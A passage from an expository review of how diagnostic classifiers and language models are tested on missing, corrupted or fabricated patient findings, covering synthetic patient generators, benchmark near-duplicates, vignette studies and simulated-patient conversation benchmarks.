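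Some evidence suggests that training on random gaps helps a model handle other kinds. Feitelberg and colleagues trained a neural network to fill only random gaps, then tested it on 42 real datasets with 11 patterns of artificial gaps, nine of them MNAR. It performed well on all 11. They attribute this to the variety of random masks, which include many of the masks that other mechanisms produce. However, networks trained for one pattern did better on that pattern, and the study measured errors in the filled values, not in diagnoses.

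The same variety lets a researcher reuse the results of a random test. For a patient with five findings, the classifier's prediction for each of the 32 possible reduced profiles is the same whatever caused the gaps, and only the probabilities of the profiles change. For the balanced patient, the same set of predictions gave a flip rate of 0.7% under independent deletion and 20% under a skipped examination. A researcher who saves the prediction for every reduced profile can therefore calculate the result for any other deletion mask without running the classifier again.

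With longer profiles, the researcher has to rely on whichever masks are drawn at random. At a deletion rate of 20%, a patient loses all seven findings from one examination in only about one draw in 78,000, so the researcher has to test the loss of a block that size separately.

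## What synthetic test cases can and cannot show

Many of the patient profiles that researchers corrupt in these tests are synthetic. Public hospital records often lack symptom data, and transcripts of medical conversations don't show whether a patient had a symptom that nobody mentioned. Researchers know the true disease and every true finding in a synthetic case, and they can generate as many cases as they need, but the cases are only as realistic as the rules used to generate them.

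### Generating a patient from a table

Synthetic test cases usually start from a table that lists, for each disease, the share of patients who have each symptom. A program first draws a disease. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each symptom and marks the symptom as present if the number is below the listed share. If a disease causes fever in 80% of patients, a cough in 70% and a rash in 5%, the random numbers 0.31, 0.85 and 0.40 produce a patient with a fever but no cough or rash. Ravuri and colleagues generated their simulated patients from physicians' ratings in a similar way.

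Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *DDXPlus*, generated about 1.3 million patients with 49 diseases that cause coughs, sore throats or breathing problems. Their frequencies came from a knowledge base that its developers compiled from more than 20,000 medical papers. The program works in four steps:

1. Draw an age and sex from New York State census data, and decide at random whether the patient has recently travelled.
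2. Draw a disease according to how common it is for that age, sex and region.
3. Draw each symptom and item of medical history from its frequency in that disease, age group and sex.
4. Give the findings to a commercial rule-based diagnostic program, and discard the patient if the program's list of possible diseases omits the true one.

### Assumptions built into the cases

The third step treats findings as independent once the disease, age and sex are known, apart from a few that the knowledge base links explicitly. The knowledge base has no general information on which findings occur together. In the simple version with one table, the probability of generating a given disease and profile is exactly the naive Bayes score, so with enough training data, no classifier can beat naive Bayes on these cases. Naive Bayes may not have this advantage with real patients.

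Independence also distorts the effect of missing findings. Suppose fever and chills each occur in 60% of patients with a disease, and a classifier predicts the disease if either is present. The table compares independent draws with a hypothetical group of real patients in whom the two usually occur together:

| | Independent draws | Linked findings |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 36% | 55% |
| Only one present | 48% | 10% |
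| Neither present | 16% | 35% |
| Sensitivity, intact profiles | 84% | 65% |
| Sensitivity after 20% deletion | 73% | 61% |

The synthetic cases overstate sensitivity on intact profiles by 19 points. They also overstate the loss from deletion, at 11 points instead of 4, because a synthetic patient with a fever is less likely to also have chills, which could still satisfy the rule if the fever were deleted. For a rule that requires both findings, the synthetic cases would understate sensitivity.

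Every synthetic patient has one of the 49 diseases on the classifier's list, so the test cases cannot show how it performs on patients with other diseases. The commercial program covers 440 diseases, and its lists of possible diagnoses for the synthetic patients included an average of 1.8 diseases from outside the 49, with about 10% of the total probability. Fansi Tchango and colleagues deleted these diseases and rescaled the remaining probabilities. If 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease outside the 49, the classifier's accuracy there cannot exceed 90%.

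The diagnosis is correct by construction because the program draws the disease before the findings, but it might not be the one a careful doctor would choose. One synthetic patient is a 79-year-old woman with a collapsed lung, chest pain that gets worse with exertion, and a history of smoking. The commercial program ranked unstable angina first, at 26%, and the collapsed lung last of seven, at 6%. A classifier that suggested a heart problem would lose a point for a sensible answer. The fourth step instead raises scores, because it removes patients whose findings point so weakly to their disease that the commercial program missed it.

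Fansi Tchango and colleagues also trained an existing question-asking program on these patients. It asked about seven questions per patient and collected only a third of the patient's findings, yet it ranked the true disease first in 99.2% of test cases. The commercial program, which received all the findings, ranked the true disease first for just over 70% of patients. The trained program probably had an advantage because it had learned the frequencies used to generate the test cases. A classifier can lose many findings and still appear robust on data this predictable.

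Training and test cases come from the same source. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark that combines DDXPlus records into patients with several conditions, reports that the original training, validation and test sets all contain the same 49 diseases. If the table lists cough in 80% of patients with a disease when the true share is 50%, the training and test sets share the error, so the test score does not reveal it.

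### Near-duplicates in the Bangla benchmark

The Bangla profiles are curated lists of symptoms for a disease, not records of individual patients, and many are almost identical. Nushra and colleagues counted the symptoms by which each test profile differed from the closest training profile. Of the 1,160 test cases across ten splits, 14 were identical to a training profile and 1,042 differed by one symptom, so 91.0% were within one symptom of a training profile. Another 98 differed by two symptoms, and six by more.

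Nearest-neighbour lookup finds the training profile with the fewest differences and copies its diagnosis. It doesn't learn which symptoms matter, but it was 95.2% accurate. Naive Bayes, the best of the trained classifiers, was only 2.3 percentage points more accurate.

Lookup works because two profiles of the same disease differ by 2.4 symptoms on average, while two profiles of different diseases differ by about 10.2. If a typical profile has about five symptoms, as estimated earlier, two profiles with no symptoms in common would differ by about ten. Most pairs of diseases in the benchmark therefore seem to share almost no symptoms, whereas doctors often have to choose between diseases that share most of their symptoms.

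In a harder version of the test, the researchers removed every training profile that had the same disease as a test profile and differed from it by at most one symptom. They kept a test profile only if its disease still had a training profile, which left 113 of 116. The trained classifiers in the table all had corrupted copies in their training data:

| Method | Standard test | After the purge | Fall |
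|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 97.5% | 94.5% | 3.0 points |
| Logistic regression | 97.4% | 93.2% | 4.2 points |
| LightGBM | 95.3% | 87.4% | 7.9 points |
| XGBoost | 95.5% | 87.3% | 8.3 points |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 95.2% | 86.8% | 8.4 points |

Some of the drop in scores may come from having less training data, because the purge removed about 98 of the 609 real profiles. The purge also left similar profiles of other diseases in place, which makes wrong diagnoses relatively closer matches. The purged scores show that the standard scores depend on near-duplicates, but for these two reasons they are not a clean estimate of performance on new patients.

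The robustness curve for naive Bayes starts at 97.5%, with intact profiles, partly because the test profiles resemble training profiles. Near-duplicates can also keep the curve high when there is little noise. If a test profile differs from a training profile by one symptom, it differs by at most two after losing a symptom, while it still differs from a typical profile of another disease by about nine.

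Near-duplicates also hide differences between classifiers. Naive Bayes leads XGBoost by 2 points on the standard test and by 7 after the purge. XGBoost's larger loss under heavy deletion may therefore partly reflect a general weakness on unfamiliar profiles that was hidden in its scores on intact inputs. Nushra and colleagues ran their corruption tests only on a standard split. Repeating them on the purged test would help separate this weakness from sensitivity to missing inputs.

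### Changing the generator instead of the patients

*NLICE* (Al-Ars, Agba and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers by altering the tables used to generate simulated patients. The researchers used SymCat, a public table with 801 diseases and 376 symptoms, and a smaller table called NLICE, in which medical specialists described 55 diseases with details such as a symptom's location, intensity and duration. They trained classifiers on patients generated from the original tables, then randomly raised or lowered the symptom probabilities by a set percentage and generated new test patients.

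| Change in probabilities | SymCat, naive Bayes | SymCat, random forest | NLICE, naive Bayes | NLICE, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.588 | 0.571 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| 10% | 0.594 | 0.580 | 0.743 | 0.895 |
| 20% | 0.600 | 0.589 | 0.753 | 0.880 |
| 30% | 0.549 | 0.533 | 0.730 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.696 | 0.679 | 0.682 | 0.834 |
| 70% | 0.441 | 0.407 | 0.658 | 0.815 |

The random forest's accuracy on NLICE patients appears to rise from 0.820 to 0.895 with a 10% change. The 0.820 may be a reporting error, because another table in the paper gives the forest's accuracy on unaltered patients as 0.974. If 0.974 is right, accuracy falls at every step, and the loss with a 70% change is 16 percentage points, not the half point that Al-Ars and colleagues report as a sign of stability.

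The SymCat results contain no such conflict, and both classifiers did best with a 50% change. The altered patients must have been easier to diagnose. For example, suppose two diseases are equally common, and a symptom occurs in 60% of patients with the first and 10% of patients with the second. A classifier that predicts the first disease when the symptom is present and the second when it is absent is correct 75% of the time. If the 60% rises by half to 90% and the 10% halves to 5%, its accuracy rises to 92.5%. If the 60% instead halves to 30% and the 10% rises by half to 15%, its accuracy falls to 57.5%.

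With hundreds of diseases, independent random changes should largely cancel out. The jagged SymCat results would make more sense if the program moved all the probabilities in a dataset in the same direction, for example up at 50% and down at 70%. Raising every probability gives patients more symptoms, which can make diagnosis much easier. In a separate experiment, naive Bayes' accuracy rose from 58.8% to 83.4% when every generated SymCat patient had at least five symptoms.

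Lowering every probability by 10% produces the same distribution of profiles as deleting 10% of findings at random, if findings are independent given the disease. Raising the probabilities does not mimic any recording error, because it adds true symptoms that fit the patient's disease. Mixing the two changes therefore does not test noisy input. Every altered patient has a complete and accurate profile, and no patient appears in both an intact and a damaged version. The experiment is still useful because it shows what happens if the table's frequencies are wrong for the population that uses the classifier.

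Al-Ars and colleagues also tested the effect of symptoms that the table leaves out, by giving each disease up to five extra symptoms that often accompany its listed ones in other diseases. On SymCat, naive Bayes' accuracy fell from 58.8% to 48.0% when the extra symptoms were as rare as the disease's least common symptom, and to 9.9% when they were as frequent as its most common one. Random false additions did far less harm in the Bangla tests. The data differ, but one likely reason is that the extra symptoms in the SymCat test point towards similar diseases.

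### Cases written by clinicians

A vignette is a short description of a fictional patient, usually written by a clinician, with an agreed diagnosis. Researchers often use vignettes to test symptom checkers, which are websites or apps that ask about symptoms and suggest possible conditions. A clinician can write a plausible combination of symptoms that drawing each symptom independently would rarely produce, but somebody has to enter the case into the program.

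*Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* (Meczner, 2024) measured how much the result depends on the person entering the vignettes. Groups of three testers entered the same 114 vignettes into one symptom checker. The first group interpreted them freely, the second was given a main complaint to enter for each case, and the third also had strict rules for answering further questions. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

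| Instructions | Kappa for the top diagnosis | Vignettes on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Free interpretation | 0.49 | 36 |
| Prescribed main complaint | 0.66 | 62 |
| Strict rules for all symptoms | 0.72 | 73 |

The three groups used different versions of the software, so the instructions may not explain all of the improvement. Even under the strict rules, accuracy was 43.9%, 50.9% or 57.0%, depending on who entered the cases. This 13-point gap is as large as many effects that perturbation tests are designed to measure. If one person enters the intact vignettes and another enters the corrupted ones, a difference between the two people can look like a lack of robustness.

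Some disagreements came from the vignettes. One described a patient with multiple sexual partners but did not mention protection, and all three testers reported unprotected sex. The program also required testers to classify a cough as dry or productive when the vignette mentioned only "cough". Such errors are concentrated where descriptions are vague or questions are awkward, so deleting inputs independently at a single rate cannot reproduce them. Meczner recommends checking each entry against the vignette and repeating the inaccurate ones. This method gave an accuracy of 56.1%. The company that makes the symptom checker funded the study and employed its researchers.

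Imperial College London's *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers* says that people entering vignettes must make assumptions that can legitimately change the program's answer. The researchers call for checks with real patients.

Test results also depend on where the vignettes come from. Kopka compared standard vignettes written by clinicians with cases from websites where patients describe their symptoms to get professional advice. The task was triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Laypeople, symptom checkers and language models all performed differently on the two kinds of vignette, with odds ratios from 1.27 to 3.41. When a program plays the patient in a conversation, its wording and how readily it mentions symptoms without being asked also affect the result.

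### Gaps in synthetic records

A researcher can also fit a statistical model to real records and draw new patients from it instead of using a table. The model may preserve links between findings that a table ignores, but developers often fail to preserve the pattern of missing values. In *Incorporating Missingness in a Framework for Generating Realistic Synthetic Randomized Controlled Trial Data*, Petrakos, Moodie and Savy (2025) found that much previous work ignored missing values or removed every patient who had any.

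Removing patients with incomplete records can change who the synthetic patients represent. Suppose half the patients in a trial have severe disease, and 40% of severe cases but only 10% of mild ones have missing data. Severe cases then make up 40% of the complete records, and a model trained on those records will generate too few severe cases. In experiments where the gaps depended on recorded data, Petrakos and colleagues always got more realistic results by modelling the gaps than by dropping patients with incomplete records.

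*OmniSynth* (Zhu, Doremus and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of synthetic health data rarely check whether patterns of missingness are preserved, and typically only compare the share of missing values in each column. A dataset can pass that check even if its missing values are no longer related to disease severity or to one another.

One study proposed four measures of missingness and tested them on diabetes and emergency-department data with artificial gaps. The combined missingness score fell steadily as more random gaps were added. However, the measure meant to detect links between gaps performed poorly when the gaps depended on patient data, which is the case that matters most here. Researchers who test classifiers on synthetic records should therefore report how the generator handled missing values before they added any corruption.

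### From artificial corruption to real data

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) was the largest early comparison of artificial and natural changes in data. It tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. The artificial changes included noise, blur and simulated fog, while the natural ones came from newly collected, unmodified photographs and videos.

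A more accurate classifier usually does better on every test, so the researchers needed a measure that removes this advantage. They defined effective robustness as

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed data − accuracy expected from the score on the original data

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to ordinary classifiers. If classifiers with 90% accuracy on the original images typically reach 78% on the new ones, a classifier that goes from 90% to 80% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

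Among the classifiers with special training or additional data, effective robustness to artificial corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on a new set of photographs. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as blur, were better predictors than the average, but none consistently predicted performance across all the natural changes.

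Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion for programs that label the parts of a street scene. Performance on artificially corrupted images had a correlation of 0.759 with performance on images taken in real bad weather or darkness. The correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and it was 0.270 when artificial brightness changes were compared with real night scenes. So an artificial error is a better guide when it affects the program in the same way as the real one.

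The two studies conflict less than their correlations suggest. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw performance, so a classifier that was better overall could score well on both kinds of image without being more robust. Taori and colleagues corrected for that advantage. Raw performance under realistic errors may be the more useful measure for a clinic choosing between classifiers, but it is weak evidence that a training method improves robustness.

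#### Evidence from diagnosis and tables

Sadi, Khan and Saber (2024), in *Automatic Differential Diagnosis using Transformer-Based Multi-Label Sequence Classification*, trained four small language models on DDXPlus patients, whose findings they had turned into written reports. They then removed 50% to 100% of each patient's medical history, or added typing errors to half the sentences. For a final test, they wrote 100 new cases with a doctor's help. The table gives F1 scores for the predicted list of possible diseases:

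| Model | Held-out DDXPlus cases | History removed | Typing errors | Doctor-assisted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.4% | 96.9% | 93.7% | 63.7% |
| Clinical BERT | 97.4% | 96.7% | 93.6% | 64.7% |
| RoBERTa | 97.3% | 96.7% | 94.5% | 65.3% |
| DistilBERT | 97.0% | 96.5% | 92.6% | 61.1% |

Removing most of the history lowered the scores by less than one point, but the doctor-assisted cases lowered them by 32 to 36 points. The researchers made these cases deliberately difficult, with new symptoms, longer sentences and different wording, so missing information alone does not explain the drop. The drop does show that a small loss under deletion is a poor guide to how a model will handle cases from outside its generator. With only 100 cases, the ranking of the four models is also uncertain.

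In *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026) tested models on patients' gut microbiome data from six datasets. They left the data for the most informative bacteria unchanged and altered the rest by removing common bacteria, setting more values to zero, or replacing zeros with false positive values. All three changes reduced performance, and false positive values consistently reduced it the most.

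In the Bangla tests, missing symptoms did more harm than false ones. Perciballi and colleagues may have found a different order because they protected the most informative inputs, whereas the Bangla tests could delete any symptom. Which type of error does more harm can therefore depend on the data and the design of the test. Both studies used artificial errors, so neither shows which type would do more harm in a clinic.

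*CAFE* (2026) presents a method for constructing new inputs from existing columns and tests it on both artificial shifts and natural changes, although its data are not medical. The natural changes are differences between years and states in US census data. The method outperformed its rivals in both settings. In two of the three census tests, one rival did worse than the unprocessed columns, so its constructed inputs made predictions on new data less reliable.

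None of these studies tests whether classifiers that tolerate random deletion of symptoms also do well on real patients' incomplete records. To find out, researchers could score a large set of symptom classifiers on intact profiles, randomly corrupted profiles and real clinic records with confirmed diagnoses. They could then calculate effective robustness on the corrupted profiles and on the clinic records, and see how closely the results agree.

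### Uses that suit synthetic cases

Synthetic cases are good for finding bugs because the researcher knows what the program should do. For example, reordering the findings should not change a classifier's prediction, and restoring a deleted finding should return the prediction to its original value. If either check fails, the program has a fault, even if no real patient resembles the test case.

Synthetic cases also suit comparisons between versions of a program. A developer can run the same cases with the same corruption draws after every update, while a new study with real patients would be slow and expensive. The maker of the symptom checker in Meczner's study keeps its vignettes private so that it can keep using them this way. But in the study of DDXPlus reports, varying the wording of the training cases raised the four models' scores on the doctor-assisted cases by 3 to 8 points while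 changing their scores on held-out cases by less than 0.2 points. Developers therefore need some cases from outside the generator to detect such improvements.

Testing on rare diseases is the third good use of synthetic cases. Fansi Tchango and colleagues raised very low disease rates to 10% before drawing patients, and DDXPlus contains more than 900 cases of Ebola, which a clinic in New York would almost never see. That is enough to estimate a classifier's sensitivity to within about 3 percentage points for patients who match the table's description of the disease.

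Precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is misleading when a rare disease is more common in the synthetic test set than in the clinic. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of cases of a rare disease and wrongly flags 1% of other patients. If the disease makes up 2% of the test set, about 65% of the flagged patients have it. In a clinic where one patient in 100,000 has the disease, only about one in 1,100 flagged patients has it. A researcher can correct for this by reweighting the results to the clinic's disease rates, if those rates are known.

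## Language models, simulated patients and real people

A conventional diagnostic classifier has to work with the profile it receives, but a language model can question the patient before making a diagnosis. Researchers test this ability with simulated conversations. One language model plays the doctor, and another plays the patient, following a case file of the patient's findings and instructions on how to behave. A third model usually compares the doctor model's diagnosis with the correct one. To test the effect of missing or corrupted inputs, the researcher alters the patient's answers instead of a list of 0s and 1s.

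The doctor model can recover a withheld symptom by asking the right question, because the patient still knows about it. But a patient who invents a symptom will probably confirm it if asked again, and nothing in the answer marks it as false. The model can detect the invention only if it conflicts with something else, such as a test result, an old record or another answer.

### Recovering withheld findings

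Language models that cannot ask questions lose accuracy on incomplete cases, as other classifiers do. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini exam-style cases in single messages, then removed either the symptoms or the test results. The model's accuracy on complete cases was 59.9% for one set and 19.3% for a harder set, and both removals clearly lowered it. *MedClarify* (2026) hid one of six categories of information at a time, such as symptoms, imaging or social history, and the accuracy of Llama 3.3 also fell.

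Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, measured how much a few questions can recover. They withheld symptoms from 1,034 synthetic cases with 32 different diagnoses. A separate program with a database of diseases and symptoms asked each simulated patient up to five yes-no questions, then passed the answers to one of five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the range across the five models:

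| Correct first guess | Without questions | After up to five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact diagnosis | 0.6–11.0% | 57.7–71.1% |
| Group of closely related diagnoses | 27.2–45.9% | 78.8–80.6% |
| Broad category of illness | 74.7–83.8% | 89.0–90.8% |

The symptoms that the patient mentioned first were usually enough to identify the broad category, and the withheld ones mattered for choosing within it.

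The top row probably overstates the value of the questions. Without the answers, the models did worse than a program that always diagnosed viral sinusitis, which would have been right in 29.0% of cases. The question-asking program also gave the models candidate diagnoses from its database, and they were never tested with the candidates but without the answers.

The program chooses each question by its expected information gain. It starts with up to eight candidate diagnoses, treats them as equally likely, and measures uncertainty as the base-2 logarithm of their number, which is 3 bits for eight candidates. A symptom linked to four of the eight leaves four candidates whatever the answer, so asking about it gains 1 bit. A symptom linked to only one candidate would settle the diagnosis if it were present, but the program gives that a probability of only one in eight, so the average gain is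 0.54 bits. If each question halves the list, which is the best expected result, three questions reduce eight candidates to one.

After each answer, the program permanently removes every diagnosis that does not match it, so one false answer can eliminate the correct diagnosis. If each of three answers had an independent 5% chance of being false, about 14% of patients would give at least one false answer. Abbasian and colleagues' simulated patients always answered correctly, which the researchers list as a limitation.

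Some tests that seem to withhold symptoms may instead delete them from the case. *A benchmark for evaluating diagnostic questioning efficiency of LLMs in patient conversations* (Aperstein, 2026) uses synthetic cases that expose 100%, 80% or 50% of the symptoms. It measures accuracy without questions, the number of questions before the correct diagnosis, and the efficiency of the question sequence. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), which covers 41 diseases and 132 symptoms, describes the same three levels as the share of symptoms given to the simulated patient. If so, half the symptoms are missing from the patient's case file at the 50% level, and no question can recover them. A test of questioning alone needs a simulated patient that is given every symptom but mentions only half of them unprompted.

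The simulated patients in *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviews, come closer to this. They begin with their main complaint and then disclose only what each question targets. If the case file doesn't cover a question, the patient says they are unsure or denies the symptom. A denial turns a gap in the file into a firm "no", just as a yes-no profile turns an unasked question into a 0.

### Withheld and invented symptoms in the same cases

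In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) directly compared simulated patients withholding information with simulated patients inventing it. They took 107 cases written for practical medical exams and kept the 85 that at least one of five language models could diagnose by talking to a cooperative patient. Each simulated patient had 8 to 16 facts to report. The doctor model had up to 20 turns to ask about them and could not order laboratory tests.

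The researchers varied five aspects of the patient's behaviour, each at a moderate and an extreme level. For example, a patient could be reluctant to disclose facts or actively withhold them, and could occasionally contradict an earlier answer or fabricate symptoms. The 17 configurations were one cooperative patient, ten patients with a single difficult behaviour and six with two. Testing each configuration on 85 cases with five doctor models produced 7,225 conversations.

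The last column of the table divides the accuracy lost to fabrication by the accuracy lost to withholding:

| Doctor model | Cooperative | Withholding | Fabricating | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 74.1% | 63.5% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 68.2% | 55.3% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 54.1% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4% | 63.5% | 49.4% | 3.4 |
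| Average | 78.8% | 68.9% | 56.5% | 2.3 |

Fabrication lowered the models' scores by 18.8 to 30.6 points, 1.7 to 3.4 times as much as withholding did. It was the only behaviour with a statistically significant effect on all five models. Withholding had a significant effect only on DeepSeek and Gemini.

Keeping only cases that some model had already solved may have inflated the scores with cooperative patients. This inflation would add the same number of points to both losses, so it cannot explain why fabrication did more harm. But each model had only one conversation per case and configuration, so the results don't show how much a score would vary across repeated conversations.

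Average accuracy with incoherent patients was 81.2%, slightly higher than with cooperative patients, and their rambling answers revealed slightly more facts. Untidy language reduces accuracy more in smaller classifiers that cannot ask questions. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, a language model rewrote clean symptom descriptions with repetition, digressions and anecdotes. The accuracy of four text classifiers fell by 10 to 19 points at the heaviest level of rewriting.

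Luo and colleagues conclude that thorough questioning recovers withheld facts but cannot make up for false ones. The evidence that it recovers withheld facts is mixed. When patients both withheld facts and dominated the conversation, the two models that normally asked the most questions lost less information than the two that asked the fewest. But DeepSeek, which took about 18 turns with cooperative patients, lost 11.8 points of accuracy when patients withheld facts, while Qwen, which took about 12 turns, lost 5.9.

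Questions can expose a false story. One patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs, but invented a headache and a painful neck that suggested meningitis. Four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. Claude asked which medicines the patient took. The patient had not been instructed to lie about these, so Claude learned about an antipsychotic and gave the right diagnosis.

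### Two faults at once

Real patients may withhold one thing and invent another. To check whether two behaviours do more harm together than their separate effects predict, Luo and colleagues calculated an observed-to-expected ratio:

O/E = (accuracy with both × accuracy with neither) / (accuracy with the first × accuracy with the second)

The calculation assumes that each behaviour independently preserves a fixed share of the correct diagnoses. On average, withholding lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 68.9%, preserving 87% of the correct diagnoses, and fabrication lowered it to 56.5%, preserving 72%. Together they should preserve about 63%, for an expected accuracy of 49.4%. The observed accuracy was 40.2%, so the ratio of observed to expected accuracy was 0.81. A ratio below 1 means that the combination did more harm than expected.

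All three combinations that included fabrication had ratios between 0.70 and 0.81, while the other three had ratios between 0.97 and 1.09. Fabrication with incoherent speech had the lowest ratio, 0.70. Incoherence did no harm alone, but adding it to fabrication lowered average accuracy from 56.5% to 40.9%, which testing one fault at a time would not have shown.

One case shows how missing and false information can reinforce each other. The patient had a harmless form of vertigo in which changes in head position set off brief episodes. All five models diagnosed it correctly when the patient only withheld facts and when the patient only gave false ones. When the patient did both, four models diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The patient had exaggerated how long the episode lasted and concealed the facts that would have corrected this. The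 fifth model, Qwen, made the correct diagnosis after asking whether the episode began with a change of head position.

When a patient combined fabrication with another behaviour, models failed 35% to 44% of the cases they had solved with a cooperative patient and with each behaviour separately. Some of these failures must be chance, since a model can solve a case once and fail it the next time. Models failed 11% to 16% of such cases with the other combinations, which had no extra joint effect on average, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the higher rate.

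### Random and misleading false findings

These results seem to contradict the tests on symptom lists. In the Bangla data, deleted symptoms did far more harm than false ones, but in MedDialBench fabrication did more harm.

The losses differ partly because the Bangla test removed more information than MedDialBench withheld. The script for the vertigo patient in MedDialBench initially hid 9 of 15 facts, but the patient would reveal them if the doctor model asked directly, explained why they mattered and offered reassurance. Across all cases, withholding lowered the share of facts disclosed by only 8 percentage points, or about one fact for a patient with 12. The Bangla test removed 70% of the symptoms and allowed no questions. The losses per missing item are fairly close, at roughly 10 points for one fact in MedDialBench and 16 for one symptom with naive Bayes in the Bangla test.

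The results for false findings differ more. About three random false symptoms lowered naive Bayes's score by 8 points, while a simulated patient who fabricated symptoms lowered the language models' scores by 22 points on average. Luo and colleagues had a language model write a script for each case that pointed towards another disease, so their false symptoms were not random.

Suppose a classifier scores the correct disease 5 points above each of 20 others, and each false symptom adds 2 points to one of those others. Three false symptoms change the diagnosis only if they all support the same wrong disease. This happens one time in 400 if the symptoms are random, but every time if somebody chooses them to fit one wrong disease.

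Some scripts also made the patient contradict true facts, for example by denying vomiting and later admitting it. Fabricating patients disclosed 6 percentage points fewer of the true facts than cooperative ones, so the 22 points are not purely the effect of added symptoms. Adding the same number of randomly chosen false symptoms would separate the effect of the false story from that of false information in general, but none of the 17 configurations does this.

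*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* also chose misleading information deliberately. A language model rated the wrong answers to each exam question by how plausible they would be as a patient's own explanation, and the simulated patient then believed the most plausible one. This test is closer to an adversarial attack than to random noise, although the simulated patient is not trying to defeat the program. Real errors can be random, as when a slip on a form adds a symptom, or can favour one diagnosis, as when a patient who fears meningitis reports several of its symptoms.

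False findings may also do less harm overall than withheld ones if fewer patients report them. Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60% to 81% of patients reported withholding relevant information and 15% to 50% of clinical assessments involved exaggerated or invented symptoms. Multiplying these shares by the average losses gives 6 to 8 points for withholding and 3 to 11 for fabrication. The estimate is rough because the shares include much milder behaviour than the scripts do.

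A model's stated confidence may give less warning of conflicting findings than of missing ones. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, asked a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to choose between Alzheimer-type and depression-related cognitive decline. The table covers the cases with moderate evidence for the Alzheimer type:

| Evidence | Accuracy | Average confidence |
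|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 85% |
| Some information missing | 78% | 69% |
| Conflicting | 44% | 73% |

Conflicting evidence caused more errors than missing evidence but lowered the model's confidence less. Each row has only nine answers, from three cases worded three ways each. The model made no errors when the moderate evidence pointed to depression instead.

### What people leave out and what they ignore

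In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated patient with real people. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants played the patient. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used the sources they would use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Both groups then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they based their choice on.

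The table gives the share of cases with at least one relevant condition at each stage:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The average falls from 94.9% to about 69% between the first two rows, then drops at least another 34 points by the final answer. More than half of the loss therefore comes after a model has mentioned a relevant condition.

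Missing input contributes to the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Two users given the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that user to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Leaving out the sudden onset, a hallmark of this condition, changed the advice. Missing symptoms explain only part of the first loss, because the models also misread some messages.

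The second loss occurs when participants choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Accuracy would still be lost at this stage even if a model handled missing symptoms perfectly.

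Participants with a language model chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but this can improve the result only a little, because the old models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario. Better questions and clearer advice could help much more.

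### Simulated users as a substitute

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participant in 300 conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the human results. The researchers told them to use simple language and not to invent symptoms, but did not tell them to forget or omit anything.

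The simulation would still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line that predicts people's accuracy in each scenario from the simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated users score 10 points higher in one scenario than in another, people do too.

| Participants' model | Slope for level of care | Slope for relevant conditions |
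|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

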